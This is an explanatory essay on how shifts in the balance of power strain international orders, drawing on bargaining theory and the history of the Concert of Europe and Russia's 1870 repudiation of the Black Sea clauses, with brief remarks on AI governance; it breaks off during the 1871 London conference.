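# Power Shifts and the Collapse of International Orders, from the Concert of Europe to AI Governance

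## How an international order depends on the distribution of power

An international order is the set of rules, institutions and shared expectations by which states, above all the most powerful, conduct their relations. States have usually founded such orders at the end of a great war, as the victors over Napoleon did at Vienna in 1814 and 1815, and the victors of the two world wars did after 1918 and 1945. The terms tend to reflect how strong each founder is at the time. The founders' relative strength later changes, because economies grow at different speeds, armies modernise or decay, and new technologies favour some countries over others, so the original terms may no longer reflect it.

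Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, credits Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the fifth-century BC war between Athens and Sparta, with the first general account of how an international order depends on the distribution of power. Sparta had headed a settled hierarchy of Greek cities. Athens, with its trade, money and fleet, outgrew its place in that hierarchy, and Spartan alarm at this growth brought on the war. Gilpin draws a general sequence from this: a dominant state arranges the system to suit its interests, a subordinate state grows faster than the rest, the two collide, and the war produces a new order that fits the new distribution of power. However, he holds that most wars come from distrust and escalation and have no such structural cause, and that even in the great wars the structure is necessary but not sufficient. Ikenberry, in *Power, Order, and Change in World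 Politics*, introduces a later set of essays that start from Gilpin's work, and most of the contributors argue against any rigid cycle of rise and decline.

### Basic terms

RAND, an American research organisation, similarly defines international order as a "body of rules, norms, and institutions" that regulates how the most important actors deal with one another. In practice these actors are the great powers, states so strong that the others cannot settle a major question without them. "Great power" began as a formal rank. According to *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes, 2017), the four main victors over France (Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia) were the first states in history to grant themselves that rank as a group, in a secret clause of a treaty of May 1814. The rank had a material basis, since mass conscription had recently allowed states to turn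 large populations into large armies.

Great-power status has never depended on strength alone, however. A study group that includes Lascurettes tried to work out who would sit in a global council of great powers today. It used eight indicators: territory, population, national product, military spending, membership of the G20 group of large economies, service on the United Nations Security Council, centrality in a region, and contributions to peacekeeping. A candidate passed an indicator by ranking in the world's top 15. Brazil, India and the European Union passed all eight, while the United States, China and Russia each passed seven. Half of the indicators measure standing and participation, so the results are not a ranking of military strength.

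The balance of power is the distribution of military and economic strength among states at a given time, and balancing is the policy of keeping it even. A power shift is any change, whatever its cause, in the relative strength of states, so a country can lose power even as it grows richer. The founding parties of an order are the states whose consent created it. In some AI agreements, they would include companies. A revisionist state wants to change the distribution of territory, rights or rank.

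### How an order records strength

Slantchev (2005) argues in *Territory and Commitment* that in 1815 territory was both the main source of a state's power and the main benefit it drew from the order, so the borders drawn at Vienna followed the negotiators' military strength rather closely. Britain and Russia, which nobody could challenge by force, achieved most of their aims, while Prussia, Austria and France repeatedly had to compromise.

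The founders of twentieth-century orders recorded the distribution of power in other forms. The United Nations Charter gives five states permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto. Each member of the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble, has a quota, a financial subscription that also determines most of its votes. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 fixed the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Each of these figures or lists dates from a particular year and stays the same until somebody changes it. A quota is easier to change than the ownership of a province, because officials can recalculate a quota with a formula (though the members still have to agree to the result), whereas one state can gain a province only if another gives it up.

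An order can also leave its members' rank partly out of its formal rules. The powers of 1815 had no formal vetoes, and Lascurettes thinks this helped them. Prussia wanted Saxony but relented when the others pressed it. With a veto, Prussia could have wrecked the congress.

### Why a gap between benefits and strength creates pressure

Gilpin argues in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that the pressure arises because a state that has gained power sees more to win from changing the system and less to lose by trying. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, turned a similar intuition into a formal model in which two states bargain over a territory and either may attack if it dislikes the offers.

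In Powell's model, the danger of war depends on the gap between what a state has and what it could expect to get by force. While the gap is small, a state would lose more by fighting than it could gain, and the probability of war is zero. As the gap widens, the probability generally rises. Suppose two states divide a territory. One holds 30 per cent but would have a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it in a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the territory's value by fighting. War is then worth 50 per cent to that state on average, so it will not keep accepting 30 per cent. If it had held 55 per cent from the start, it would have had no reason to fight.

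Powell argues that peace is safest when the division of benefits mirrors the division of power, whether or not power is evenly spread. This contradicts two older schools of thought, one holding that peace is safest when power is even and the other that it is safest when one side is far stronger. Powell reasons that a weakening state will accept worse terms, but its rival, knowing this, will ask for more, and these changes have opposite effects on the risk of war. His argument might explain why decades of statistical work on the question gave such contradictory results. One early study, by J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey, found that even distributions of power were more peaceful in the nineteenth century and lopsided ones in the twentieth.

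There is some direct evidence that a gap between power and benefits makes conflict more likely. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, repeated a 2008 study with a better measure of relative strength. They reversed its conclusion, finding that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had a preponderance of power.

But a gap does not have to end in war. In the example above, the stronger state would get 50 per cent from fighting and its neighbour 30, so both would prefer any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 per cent. In Powell's model, two states that know each other's strength and willingness to fight always find such a division, and war occurs only when there is uncertainty about how willing the other side is to use force. But the model holds the balance of power fixed, which Powell calls a serious limitation.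 If power can shift during the bargaining, another problem arises that even complete information does not remove.

An expected shift in bargaining power can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. For example, a bakery owner wants to take on a gifted pastry cook as junior partner, with 70 per cent of the profit going to the owner and 30 to the cook. Within two years, however, customers will be coming for the cook's cakes, and the cook could then threaten to open a shop across the street unless the profit is split equally. The cook promises never to do that, perhaps sincerely, but the owner has little reason to rely on the promise and may decide to go on alone, even though both would earn more as partners.

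This is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot make a believable promise because it will later have both the power and the motive to break it. The baker could ask a court to enforce a contract, but no court has the force to hold a great power to its word. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gave commitment problems and private information about strength and resolve as the two main reasons why rational states might fight. Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism underlies several kinds of conflict that had seemed separate, including preventive war (a war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later) and disputes over assets, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938, that would change who can win the next dispute. Formal theory addresses how fast power must shift before bargaining fails.

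Without a court to enforce it, an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it out of self-interest, given how it expects the others to respond. According to Slantchev, a state may keep an agreement because it is satisfied with what it has or because it fears what others would do if it broke the agreement. The threat works only if the states making it would have an interest in carrying it out and could do enough damage. A power shift can undermine both satisfaction and deterrence at once, because the rising state has reason to want more and the states that might punish it are weaker by comparison.

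### Four outcomes for an agreement under strain

After the balance of power changes, the agreement can have one of four outcomes. War may accompany any of them, so it is not a separate outcome.

- Negotiated revision: the parties change the terms by consent and the order continues. In 1818 the four powers that had defeated France ended their occupation of the country and admitted it to their alliance.
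- Lawful exit: a party leaves by a route that the agreement or general treaty law allows. Usually this is a withdrawal clause, which lets a party go on stated conditions after a notice period. Japan gave such notice in December 1934 and so freed itself from the naval ratio.
- Open breach: a party stops obeying a rule that still binds it. Russia did so in 1870, while France and Prussia were at war with each other, when it repudiated the limits on its position in the Black Sea that it had accepted after the Crimean War.
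- Survival in name only: the texts and the meetings remain, but states no longer use them to settle what matters most to them. Lascurettes describes the European order after 1856 in this way. The powers went on holding conferences, some of them successful, but had given up the principle of settling Europe's political and territorial questions together.

These can follow one another. The last is by far the hardest to date, which is partly why historians place the end of that European order anywhere between the early 1820s and 1914.

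### Power that shifts, power that was misjudged, and orders that never fitted

The balance of power often changed when an international order collapsed, but such a change does not explain every collapse. The settlement of 1815 gave Prussia land that later brought it control of roads, waterways and markets across Germany, and with them great economic power. Slantchev notes that not even the Prussians foresaw this at the time. This was a power shift in the full sense, because the terms fitted the parties' real strength when they signed but no longer did later.

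In other cases the founders misjudged how strong states were, and an event later corrected them. For decades after 1815, European statesmen treated Russia as the strongest state on the continent, a match for perhaps any two of the others. Its armies then performed miserably in the Crimean War, exposing the strain on the Russian economy. A RAND study by Tellis and colleagues (2000) gives two modern examples, the Soviet Union and Iraq, which ranked as significant powers on some standard indicators until the Soviet Union collapsed from within and Iraq proved ineffectual in war. A change in what people know about a state's strength can be just as disruptive as a real shift in power, since states act on their estimates of one another. Better information might help with this problem, but a clause that adjusts an agreement to economic growth would not.

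An order may also fail to match the distribution of power from its first day. The League of Nations, founded after the First World War to keep the peace, began work in 1920 without the United States, Germany or Soviet Russia. Their absence made the League weak without any shift in power or any misjudgment of those countries' size.

One way to tell the cases apart is to compare an order's founding terms with the real distribution of power at the time and with what people believed it to be. If the terms matched real strength then but later stopped matching it, power shifted. If they matched only what people believed, power was misjudged and later revealed. If they matched neither, the order was mismatched from the start. A single case can combine these explanations. Russia's weakness in 1854 was partly old but newly visible, and probably partly a result of Britain and France industrialising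 faster over the previous forty years. Some orders broke down over ideology or domestic politics while the balance of power was fairly steady, and none of the three descriptions fits them.

### Measuring national power

Showing that power has shifted requires a way to measure it. The most common measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Manufacturing output is a closer guide to what a country could build in a long war, and military spending to what it is building now. All three can mislead. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, notes that Nigeria's GDP rose by 89 per cent overnight when the country revised its statistical methods in 2014, but nobody thought it had become almost twice as powerful. Military spending measures inputs rather than the military strength they produce. Cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corruption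 all raise it, and a figure for one year leaves out weapons bought in earlier years.

Political scientists therefore often measure power with a composite index. The most widely used is the Composite Index of National Capability, which is included in Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a data set that covers 1816 to 2022 and grew out of the work of Singer, Bremer and Stuckey. The index averages a state's shares of the world total in a given year for six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A state with 10 per cent of the world's people, 20 per cent of its city-dwellers, 30 per cent each of its steel production and energy consumption, and 15 per cent each of its military personnel and spending would score 0.20.

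The compilers warn that the data vary greatly in quality and that comparisons over time need caution. A single error can greatly distort a score. Russia's score for 2000 fell from 0.11 to 0.05 when the compilers corrected a mistyped figure for its military personnel from 15,200 to 1,004.

A larger difficulty is that the index predicts little. Carroll and Kenkel found that the usual ratio of two states' capabilities forecasts the outcome of militarised disputes between them barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data, and it did about ten times better, so some of the fault must lie in the simple averaging. Kitchen makes the deeper objection that money, ships and diplomatic skill have no common unit, and that one kind of strength seldom converts into another. The United States was clearly more powerful than North Vietnam in the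 1960s and still did not get its way. Whether a state's rank or the size of its lead matters depends on the field. Such measures are probably good enough to detect a change as large as Germany's rise in the nineteenth century, but not to decide which of two nearly equal states is ahead. They also reflect the economy of the period that produced them, so the composite index counts iron and steel but not computing power.

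AI is an unusual case because it could shift power among the very states that sign an agreement to govern it. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state has developed superintelligent AI.

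## The Concert of Europe from Vienna to the Crimean War, 1814–1856

The Concert of Europe was the practice by which Britain, Russia, Austria, Prussia and, from 1818, France managed the politics of the continent together after the Napoleonic Wars. It had no headquarters, staff or charter. The great powers did not fight one another for almost forty years, until Britain and France went to war with Russia in 1854. Scholars still disagree about whether the arrangement worked because of what states stood to gain and lose or because of the principles they shared. The answer affects any explanation of its end, since the balance of power and shared principles can each change without the other.

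### The settlement of 1814–1818

The four allies laid the foundation for the Concert while still fighting Napoleon. In the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814, they promised to make peace with France only as a group and to keep their alliance for at least twenty years after the war. According to Lascurettes, no state had ever made such a long commitment.

The Congress of Vienna began redrawing the map of Europe in the autumn of 1814, and the fate of Poland decided much of the settlement. Tsar Alexander I of Russia wanted most of the Duchy of Warsaw, the Polish state that Napoleon had created. He told the French delegate, Talleyrand, that he had 200,000 men there and that the others could try to drive them out, which none of them did. Prussia, which lost Polish land as a result, claimed all of Saxony in exchange. Austria and Britain resisted, so Prussia settled for part of Saxony and a large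 block of territory on the Rhine. Austria gave up Belgium and took compensation in northern Italy.

The allies also built a barrier around France, made up of an enlarged Kingdom of the Netherlands (which now included Belgium), Prussia on the Rhine, a neutral Switzerland and a strengthened Kingdom of Sardinia. More than 350 German states had existed before Napoleon. The allies kept only 38 and joined them in a loose confederation under Austrian leadership. The Vienna Final Act of June 1815 combined more than a hundred territorial agreements into one treaty. The political scientist Jennifer Mitzen, whom Lascurettes quotes, thinks combining them mattered because it made every signatory responsible for the whole treaty.

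Napoleon had meanwhile escaped from exile and lost again at Waterloo. In November 1815 the allies cut France back to its 1790 borders, imposed an indemnity of 700 million francs, and stationed an army of occupation there. These were mild terms after two decades of war. The Duke of Wellington, the British commander, had argued that if France lost too much territory, it would wait for a chance to take it back.

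On the same day, the four victors signed the Quadruple Alliance, renewing their Chaumont commitment and agreeing to meet at fixed periods to discuss how to keep the peace in Europe. At the first of these meetings, at Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818, they withdrew their troops from France and admitted it to the group. They still distrusted France, however, so they also renewed their alliance against it and told the French government in confidence that they had done so.

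Lascurettes counts 26 meetings. Fewer than ten were congresses, attended by rulers or their foreign ministers, and the rest were conferences of ambassadors. After 1822 the leading statesmen rarely met in person.

### The rules of the Concert

The powers wrote down very little about how the system should operate. Lascurettes finds four rules that have a firm basis in the treaties and in the work of historians:

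1. The great powers have a special status, which entitles them to decide the political shape of the continent.
2. Nobody changes the territorial status quo alone. Changes need the consent of the great powers, or at least consultation with them.
3. The great powers meet from time to time to consult and to settle disputes.
4. In deciding which states deserve recognition and protection, they favour those with conservative, non-revolutionary governments.

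Lascurettes regards joint control over territorial change as the core of the system. The preference for conservative governments is the hardest rule to find in the treaties, and it caused the most trouble. After revolutions broke out in Spain and Naples in 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia declared at the Congress of Troppau that they had the right to use force to reverse revolutions in other states. The British foreign secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, rejected a general right of this kind, but he did not object to Austria restoring order in Naples, which he considered Austria's business. The powers never resolved this disagreement, and it widened after 1830, when more liberal governments came to power in Paris and London.

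### Slantchev's argument: a settlement that enforced itself

Slantchev doubts that rules were the main reason the great powers kept the peace. He compares the Concert with the previous century. Between 1715 and 1814, European states fought 34 wars, 23 of them over territory, and great powers fought one another in 20. During the Concert they fought 13, of which five involved territorial claims and only one, the Crimean War, set great powers against each other. The second period is less than half as long, so wars overall were about as frequent as before, but war between great powers almost disappeared. Slantchev assumes that governments wanted much the same things in both periods and looks for a change in what they could expect to gain by fighting.

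His explanation begins with military strength. In 1816 Russia had 800,000 men under arms, Britain 255,000, Austria 220,000, France 132,000 and Prussia 130,000. The Russian army was larger than the other four combined, though much less ready for war than its size suggested, and the British navy had no equal. This is why Russia and Britain did so well at Vienna. Russia took its share of Poland, and Britain kept the congress from discussing maritime rights or the colonies it had captured. Both then had more to lose than to gain from another war in Europe.

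Of the other three, Austria received enough territory in Italy to have a stake in the settlement. France and Prussia had the most to gain from changing it, but under the new borders neither could expand without harming several other powers. A French advance would threaten the Prussian Rhineland, Austrian Italy, or the Netherlands, which Britain cared about. Prussia could not expand within Germany without alarming Austria, and it lay between France and Russia.

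The system needed no outside enforcer because states injured by a breach would be defending their own interests, which made the threat of enforcement believable. Collective security, by contrast, requires all members to resist any attack, which tempts each to leave the work to the others. The powers of 1815 did not take on that obligation. In a memorandum at Aix-la-Chapelle, the British delegates explained that the treaties entitled every state to resent a breach but obliged none to act, and that enforcement would fall to whichever states the breach had injured.

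The eighteenth century had lacked these conditions. Any settlement was provisional because armies were too expensive to risk in decisive battles, rulers routinely traded provinces, and the many small states of central Europe gave them plenty of opportunities to make deals at someone else's expense.

If the argument is right, dissatisfied powers would occasionally test the others' resolve and retreat when they met resistance, and the powers would accept a new border if it left everyone's incentives intact. A Russian attempt to take more of Europe would have counted against the argument, as would an unopposed French or Prussian seizure of land.

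### Belgium, 1830–32

In 1830 the Belgians revolted against their Dutch king, weakening the barrier of states around France. Tsar Nicholas I, who had succeeded Alexander in 1825, mobilised troops to suppress the revolt, but they could reach Belgium by land only through Prussia. The Prussians disliked the revolt too, but France had warned that it would resist an intervention, and Prussia would have faced the first French attack. In late November an uprising in Warsaw diverted the Russian army.

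France was tempted to annex part of Belgium, but its government knew that this would mean war with the rest of Europe. Louis-Philippe, whom a revolution had just put on the French throne, turned down a Belgian proposal to make his second son king of Belgium.

The five powers met in London, agreed to separate Belgium from the Netherlands and renounced any territorial gain. When the Dutch attacked in August 1831, a French army drove them back. France then sought a small border adjustment, but Britain opposed it and France settled for the demolition of some frontier forts. In 1832 French troops returned to force the Dutch out of Antwerp while Britain blockaded Dutch ports. The French left three days after the Dutch surrendered. All five powers guaranteed Belgium's permanent neutrality. Neutral Belgium now served as a check on France, replacing the combined state that the allies had created for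 that purpose in 1815.

This closely fits Slantchev's account, in which France deterred Prussia, the others deterred France, and the powers allowed a change that did not alter the main incentives. But Rendall (2006), in *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe*, uses archives and diplomatic correspondence to ask whether deterrence was necessary. He agrees that fear of France was enough to hold Prussia back, but thinks Prussia would probably not have intervened anyway, which would make Belgium weaker evidence for deterrence than it seems. King Frederick William III hated war, his army relied on non-professional soldiers, and his officials believed the public would support a war only if France attacked first.

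### The Eastern crisis, 1839–41

The second crisis began in the Ottoman Empire. Mehemet Ali, the viceroy of Egypt, was in theory a subject of the sultan, but he held Syria, and in 1839 his army routed the sultan's. France backed him. In July 1840 Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia signed a convention without France, offering him hereditary rule in Egypt and ordering him out of northern Syria.

Much of the French public demanded war, and the government mobilised close to half a million men. The prime minister, Adolphe Thiers, hoped that this would frighten the others into concessions. Louis-Philippe feared losing control of events and was unwilling to fight four powers alone, so in October he forced Thiers out. The interior minister later admitted that France would have needed another eight or nine months to prepare for war. In July 1841 France joined the other powers in signing a new convention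 on the Turkish Straits and returned to the Concert.

The crisis over Syria is better evidence of deterrence than Belgium, because France was dissatisfied and many of its people wanted to fight. Slantchev takes it as proof that the old wartime alliance was still a credible threat after 25 years. But Syria lay outside the Vienna settlement, so the borders of 1815 cannot explain why the four powers objected to French policy there, though they help explain why France could do so little in response. Its obvious targets were Austria in Italy and Prussia on the Rhine, and an attack on either would have reopened the whole European settlement.

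### Norms, meetings or power politics?

In the best-known rival account, the historian Paul Schroeder agrees that Britain and Russia dominated Europe and that no coalition could have balanced them. He argues that they stayed moderate because statesmen had changed, having learned from the Napoleonic Wars to respect the law and one another's rights. Slantchev objects that Schroeder infers this change from the good behaviour it is supposed to explain. It is also unclear why statesmen with these new principles went back to war so readily after 1853.

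The political scientist Robert Jervis argues that concerts arise after wars against a state that tried to dominate the others. The winners have seen the damage a great war does, are used to working together, and restrain themselves because they expect the others to do the same. This explanation depends less on a change of heart. Slantchev answers that the winners of 1814 nearly went to war with one another over Saxony within months, and that several other long wars did not produce such restraint.

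Mitzen raises a different objection, pointing out that the leaders themselves did not believe the new map could keep the peace, so they added an article on consultation to the alliance of November 1815. This is a difficulty for Slantchev's argument, although the British memorandum of 1818 shows that at least one government understood enforcement much as he does.

Korina Kagan, who examined how the powers handled the Ottoman question between 1821 and 1841, takes the sceptical position. Lindley's *Avoiding Tragedy in Power Politics* reports Kagan's conclusion that the case contains too much ordinary power politics for the Concert to remain the leading example of an institution that restrains states in matters of security. Lindley takes a middle position, arguing that the meetings helped by spreading information, not by changing anyone's values. Five powers that can talk only in pairs need ten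 separate meetings before each has heard all the others. In four of the five early crises Lindley studied, meeting together modestly increased what the powers knew about one another's intentions, which made threats work faster and with less risk of war.

One of his main examples is the dispute over Poland and Saxony. Austria, Britain and France signed a secret alliance on 3 January 1815 and revealed it the next day, and Russia and Prussia backed down. Rendall argues instead that Alexander had shown he wanted a compromise before the alliance existed, and that he already had what he wanted in Poland. In Rendall's account, only Prussia really gave way, once it had lost Russian support.

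Russia is the most informative case, because it was the power that the others could least easily stop. In 1829, at the end of a war with the Ottoman Empire, Russian troops were approaching Constantinople. Britain and France had prepared no response, and neither Nicholas nor his foreign minister, Count Nesselrode, expected immediate resistance, but Russia still made peace. Internal papers that Rendall quotes give several reasons: a weak Ottoman neighbour was safer than whatever might replace it, Russia already had more land than it could use, and the other powers would eventually combine against a Russia that took too much. In the 1821 crisis, by contrast, Alexander had explained his restraint mainly as a way to keep the powers united.

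So the norms that Schroeder describes probably influenced Alexander. Slantchev's idea of a satisfied power fits Nicholas better, though he also had some fear of the distant future. Rendall also stresses temperament, noting that neither tsar shared the ambition of their grandmother, Catherine the Great, to put a member of the dynasty on a throne in Constantinople. The settlement made restraint sensible for Russia, but a more reckless ruler with the same borders might have gone further, so the borders alone don't fully explain Russia's restraint.

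### How the Concert broke down

The settlement of 1815 covered Europe but left out the Ottoman Empire. The Ottomans had not taken part in the war against Napoleon, so the victors had no defeated enemy there whose land they could divide. *A Priceless Grace?*, a study of Ottoman, Russian, British and French archives, also examines the Ottoman cabinet's own reasons for its decisions about the new European order. Whatever the cause, the omission left Britain and Russia without an agreed division of interests in the region where they were most likely to clash.

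Slantchev argues that Louis Napoleon, the first emperor's nephew, who became Emperor Napoleon III in 1852, exploited this gap. He could not change the borders of Europe while Russia supported them, so he looked for a quarrel that would turn Russia away from supporting them. He found one in a dispute over which country should protect Christians in the Ottoman Empire. Nicholas may have misread his position. Nobody had stopped him in 1828, France had stood alone in 1840, and Austria was in his debt because Russian troops had crushed the Hungarian revolt for it in 1849. He sent his army into Ottoman territory in July 1853, and Britain and France went to war against him the following year. Austria did not fight, but it forced the Russians out of the Danubian Principalities, in what is now Romania. As a result, it lost Russia's friendship without gaining Britain's or France's.

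The peace of 1856 limited Russia's position in the Black Sea, which the Russians found humiliating. Nicholas had died during the war, and his successor, Alexander II, turned to reform at home. He also stopped defending the European settlement and began to cooperate with Napoleon III in undoing it. Within a few years Russia, which had done the most to guarantee the order, had become a revisionist power.

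This mattered because Britain had largely withdrawn from continental affairs, leaving Russia as the main restraint on both dissatisfied powers. Napoleon III went to war with Austria in Italy in 1859. Prussia, which no longer had to worry about its eastern border, was free to turn against Austria or France and eventually fought both.

### Schleswig-Holstein, twice

Slantchev illustrates the effect by comparing two crises over Schleswig and Holstein, duchies that the Danish king ruled and German nationalists claimed. Both crises began when Denmark tried to absorb Schleswig through a new constitution. Both times the duchies appealed to the German Confederation, and Prussia came to their aid.

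In 1848 Russia, with British and French backing, warned Prussia against invading Denmark. King Frederick William IV sought an armistice without waiting for the German parliament in Frankfurt to authorise it. In the settlement of 1851, the Danes promised not to incorporate Schleswig, and Prussia and Austria dropped the German claims. In 1864 no such warning held Prussia back, and it joined Austria in driving the Danes out of Schleswig.

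The comparison is useful because the place, the dispute and the main challenger were the same. But other things had changed besides Russia's attitude. Austria fought beside Prussia in 1864, and Otto von Bismarck, who now directed Prussian policy, was far more willing to use force than the earlier kings and ministers. Prussia had also been in the middle of a revolution in 1848. The two crises support the claim that Russian opposition had restrained Prussia, but they cannot show that the end of that opposition was enough to cause the war of 1864.

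### Did a power shift end the Concert?

Germany did not unite until 1871, fifteen years after the Crimean War ended, so the rise of a united Germany cannot have broken the Concert unless the Concert ended much later than that war. Müller (2019), in *The Concert of Europe*, argues that it lasted until 1914 and that its norms constrained even its own members. For example, French and British mediation helped Switzerland keep Neuchâtel, which the Prussian king claimed. He also notes that the powers met most often between 1849 and 1869. But great powers fought each other in the Crimea, Italy and Germany during those years, so the frequent meetings may show only that there were many crises to discuss.

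If the Concert of 1815 did end in the 1850s, a power shift does little to explain why. Rendall finds no large change in the balance of power by the time of the Crimean War, and attributes the war to Nicholas's stubbornness, British and French domestic politics, Ottoman manoeuvres or some mixture of the three. Industrial growth had probably strengthened Britain and France relative to Russia, but there is no sign that this led anyone to act in 1853.

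Russia's exaggerated reputation for strength explains more. Before the war, it encouraged Nicholas to take risks and led many people in the West to believe that a fairly contented country was eager to expand.

The weakness that the war exposed would not by itself have turned Russia against the settlement. A weakened but satisfied Russia would still have had reason to support Austria and discourage France, at least through diplomacy. Russia did the reverse because the peace had taken away part of what made the old order worth defending. In Powell's model, danger comes from a gap between a state's power and its benefits. That gap can open when a state grows stronger, but also when others take benefits away, as the victors did in 1856 to the country on which the system most depended.

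Lascurettes dates the decisive damage earlier, to the revolutions of 1848, which makes the Crimean War more a symptom of the Concert's decline than its cause. The revolutions forced out Prince Metternich, the Austrian minister and the last of the Concert's architects. They also brought in leaders who had little experience of the system and had to pay more attention to public opinion at home. Cooperation with unpopular foreign governments became harder to defend, and each breach of the rules made the next one easier.

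The events of the next few years do not fit this very well. The encyclopedia article *Concert of Europe* credits the powers with declining to exploit one another's troubles in 1848 and 1849, and Russia even rescued the Austrian Empire. The joint warning to Prussia over Denmark also came after the revolutions had begun. Deterrence was still working in 1850, when Prussia tried to organise a union of German states under its own leadership and gave up after Austria issued an ultimatum.

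But the revolutions of 1848 did bring Louis Napoleon to power. He then found the weak point in the settlement, and Slantchev holds him responsible for wrecking the system. The two explanations are therefore closer than they appear.

The powers had absorbed national revolts in Greece and Belgium without destroying the settlement, by creating new states and making sure that none of the five gained too much from them. National movements in Italy and Germany were more dangerous because an existing state, Sardinia in Italy and Prussia in Germany, could hope to lead them. Such a state had more to gain from breaking the settlement, so deterring it took a stronger threat, which Russia no longer supplied after 1856.

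Prussia was also drawing new strength from its Rhineland territories, and Slantchev concedes that an order tied to fixed borders could not adjust to this. He suspects that the Concert could not have contained Prussia for much longer even without the Crimean War. This cannot be tested, because Russia had already stopped defending the order by the time Prussia was strong enough to challenge it.

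## Treaty revision and the rise of Germany, 1856–1914

The Crimean War turned Russia from the main defender of the European settlement into a revisionist state. Russia most wanted to change the treaty terms on the Black Sea, and a conference in 1871 accepted the change but declared the way Russia had pursued it unlawful. A second period of cooperation among the powers began at Berlin in 1878 and lasted about thirty years, while German industry caught up with British industry. Historians still disagree over whether that shift, or a different one between Germany and Russia, contributed much to the war of 1914.

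### The Black Sea clauses

The peace treaty of March 1856 opened the Black Sea to the merchant ships of every nation and closed it to warships "formally and in perpetuity" (Article XI, reprinted in The Times' *Russia and the Treaties of 1856* during the later crisis). In Article XIII, Russia and the Ottoman Empire promised to have no naval arsenals on the Black Sea coast. A separate convention allowed each of them six small steamers and four lighter vessels for policing, and nobody could change it without the consent of all the signatories. Two weeks later Britain, France and Austria signed a further treaty, promising one another to enforce the settlement.

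The rule bound both Russia and the Ottoman Empire, but the sultan could keep a fleet in the Turkish Straits or the Aegean and bring it into the Black Sea as soon as war broke out, while Russia's other main fleet was in the Baltic. The powers did not impose a comparable restriction on another great power until they disarmed Germany in 1919.

Even so, Russia lost more status than security. According to Mosse (1961), in *The End of the Crimean System*, a senior Russian official told the Prussian envoy in September 1870 that Russia would probably neither refortify Sevastopol nor keep a strong squadron in the Black Sea, but wanted its sovereign rights back. Distefano (2004), in *Le Protocole de Londres du 17 janvier 1871*, reports that Russia's Black Sea fleet did stay small, and was no larger when Russia next fought the Ottomans, six years after the clauses ended, than it had been in 1871.

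### Why Russia waited until 1870

Russian diplomats brought up the Black Sea in one European crisis after another, but they could do little while the three guarantors might still act together. By the autumn of 1870 the guarantors could no longer do so, because Prussia had defeated Austria in 1866 and was now defeating France. Napoleon III was a prisoner, and the French army at Metz surrendered on 27 October, four days before the Russian foreign minister, Prince Gorchakov, sent out his circular.

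Russia had helped bring this about. Its friendly neutrality let Prussia move troops from its eastern border to the French front, and fear of a Russian attack discouraged Austria-Hungary from helping France. Bismarck had promised support over the Black Sea in return. He would have preferred to wait a few weeks, until he had finished with France, but Gorchakov answered that it was too late to stop. Gorchakov may also have suspected that Prussia would be less generous once it no longer needed Russia.

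That left Britain, which had no ally on the continent and little wish to fight. William Gladstone, now prime minister, had told the House of Commons in 1856 that neutralisation would be "a series of pitfalls" in wartime. Lord Granville, his foreign secretary, passed on the war secretary's opinion that Dover Castle could not resist an ironclad, a new type of armoured warship.

The balance had moved in Russia's favor by 1870 because Austria and France, two of the three states that had promised to enforce the treaty, had lost wars to Prussia. Russia was not much stronger than it had been a few years earlier.

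### Gorchakov's circular

The circular of 31 October 1870 announced that Tsar Alexander II no longer considered himself bound by the treaty so far as it restricted his sovereignty in the Black Sea. In the main passages, which Distefano reproduces, Gorchakov argued that others had broken the treaty first. The powers had tolerated a series of revolutions in Moldavia and Wallachia, the core of the future Romania, and had let foreign warships through the Straits. He also argued that the terms were unequal, because the Ottomans could keep any number of warships in the Aegean and the Straits, and that ironclads, which nobody had foreseen in 1856, made the inequality worse. The Spectator's *News of the Week*, summarising the circular, also reported the complaint that Britain and France could keep fleets in the Mediterranean while Russia's southern coast lay undefended.

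The complaint about breaches was rather weak. *The 1871 London Declaration, Rebus Sic Stantibus and A Primitivist View* (Bederman, 1988) cites a British report that listed nine unlawful passages of warships through the Straits between 1862 and 1869, one of them by a Russian ship. Romania had no navy and could hardly threaten anyone. The point about ironclads was stronger, since a new weapon had changed what the restrictions meant in practice.

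Three weeks later Gorchakov argued more broadly in a dispatch to Vienna that Europe was no longer the Europe that had signed the treaty. Lawyers called this doctrine *rebus sic stantibus*, the idea that a treaty binds only while the circumstances behind it last. *Fundamental Change of Circumstances* (Schwelb, 1969) discusses the much narrower modern rule and mentions a precedent from July 1870. Count Beust, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, had ended an agreement with the papacy that month on the ground that the new dogma of papal infallibility had changed the other party. Yet in November Beust professed "extreme astonishment" at what Gorchakov had done.

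In his reply of 10 November, Granville asked who had the power to release a state from a treaty and did not address the merits of the Russian case. He argued that if any signatory could decide for itself that the terms had lapsed, every treaty would depend on the discretion of each state that had signed it.

Gorchakov told the British ambassador that Britain would never have yielded to a diplomatic request but was too prudent to reject an accomplished fact. He was probably right about Britain, whose government had guarded the clauses closely for fourteen years while it still had allies to help enforce them. *The Treaty of 1856*, a newspaper report of 19 November, printed a semi-official comment from Vienna that Russia would have got the same result by asking. There is some support for this view. Beust had shown sympathy for the Russian position in 1867, and Earl Russell, a former British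 prime minister, privately considered the restriction too degrading for a power like Russia.

### The London formula of 1871

War seemed possible for some weeks. Odo Russell, the British envoy at Prussian headquarters in Versailles, told Bismarck that Britain would fight for the treaty with or without allies. Gladstone complained that the threat had no foundation. Granville replied that Britain had succeeded entirely because others believed it.

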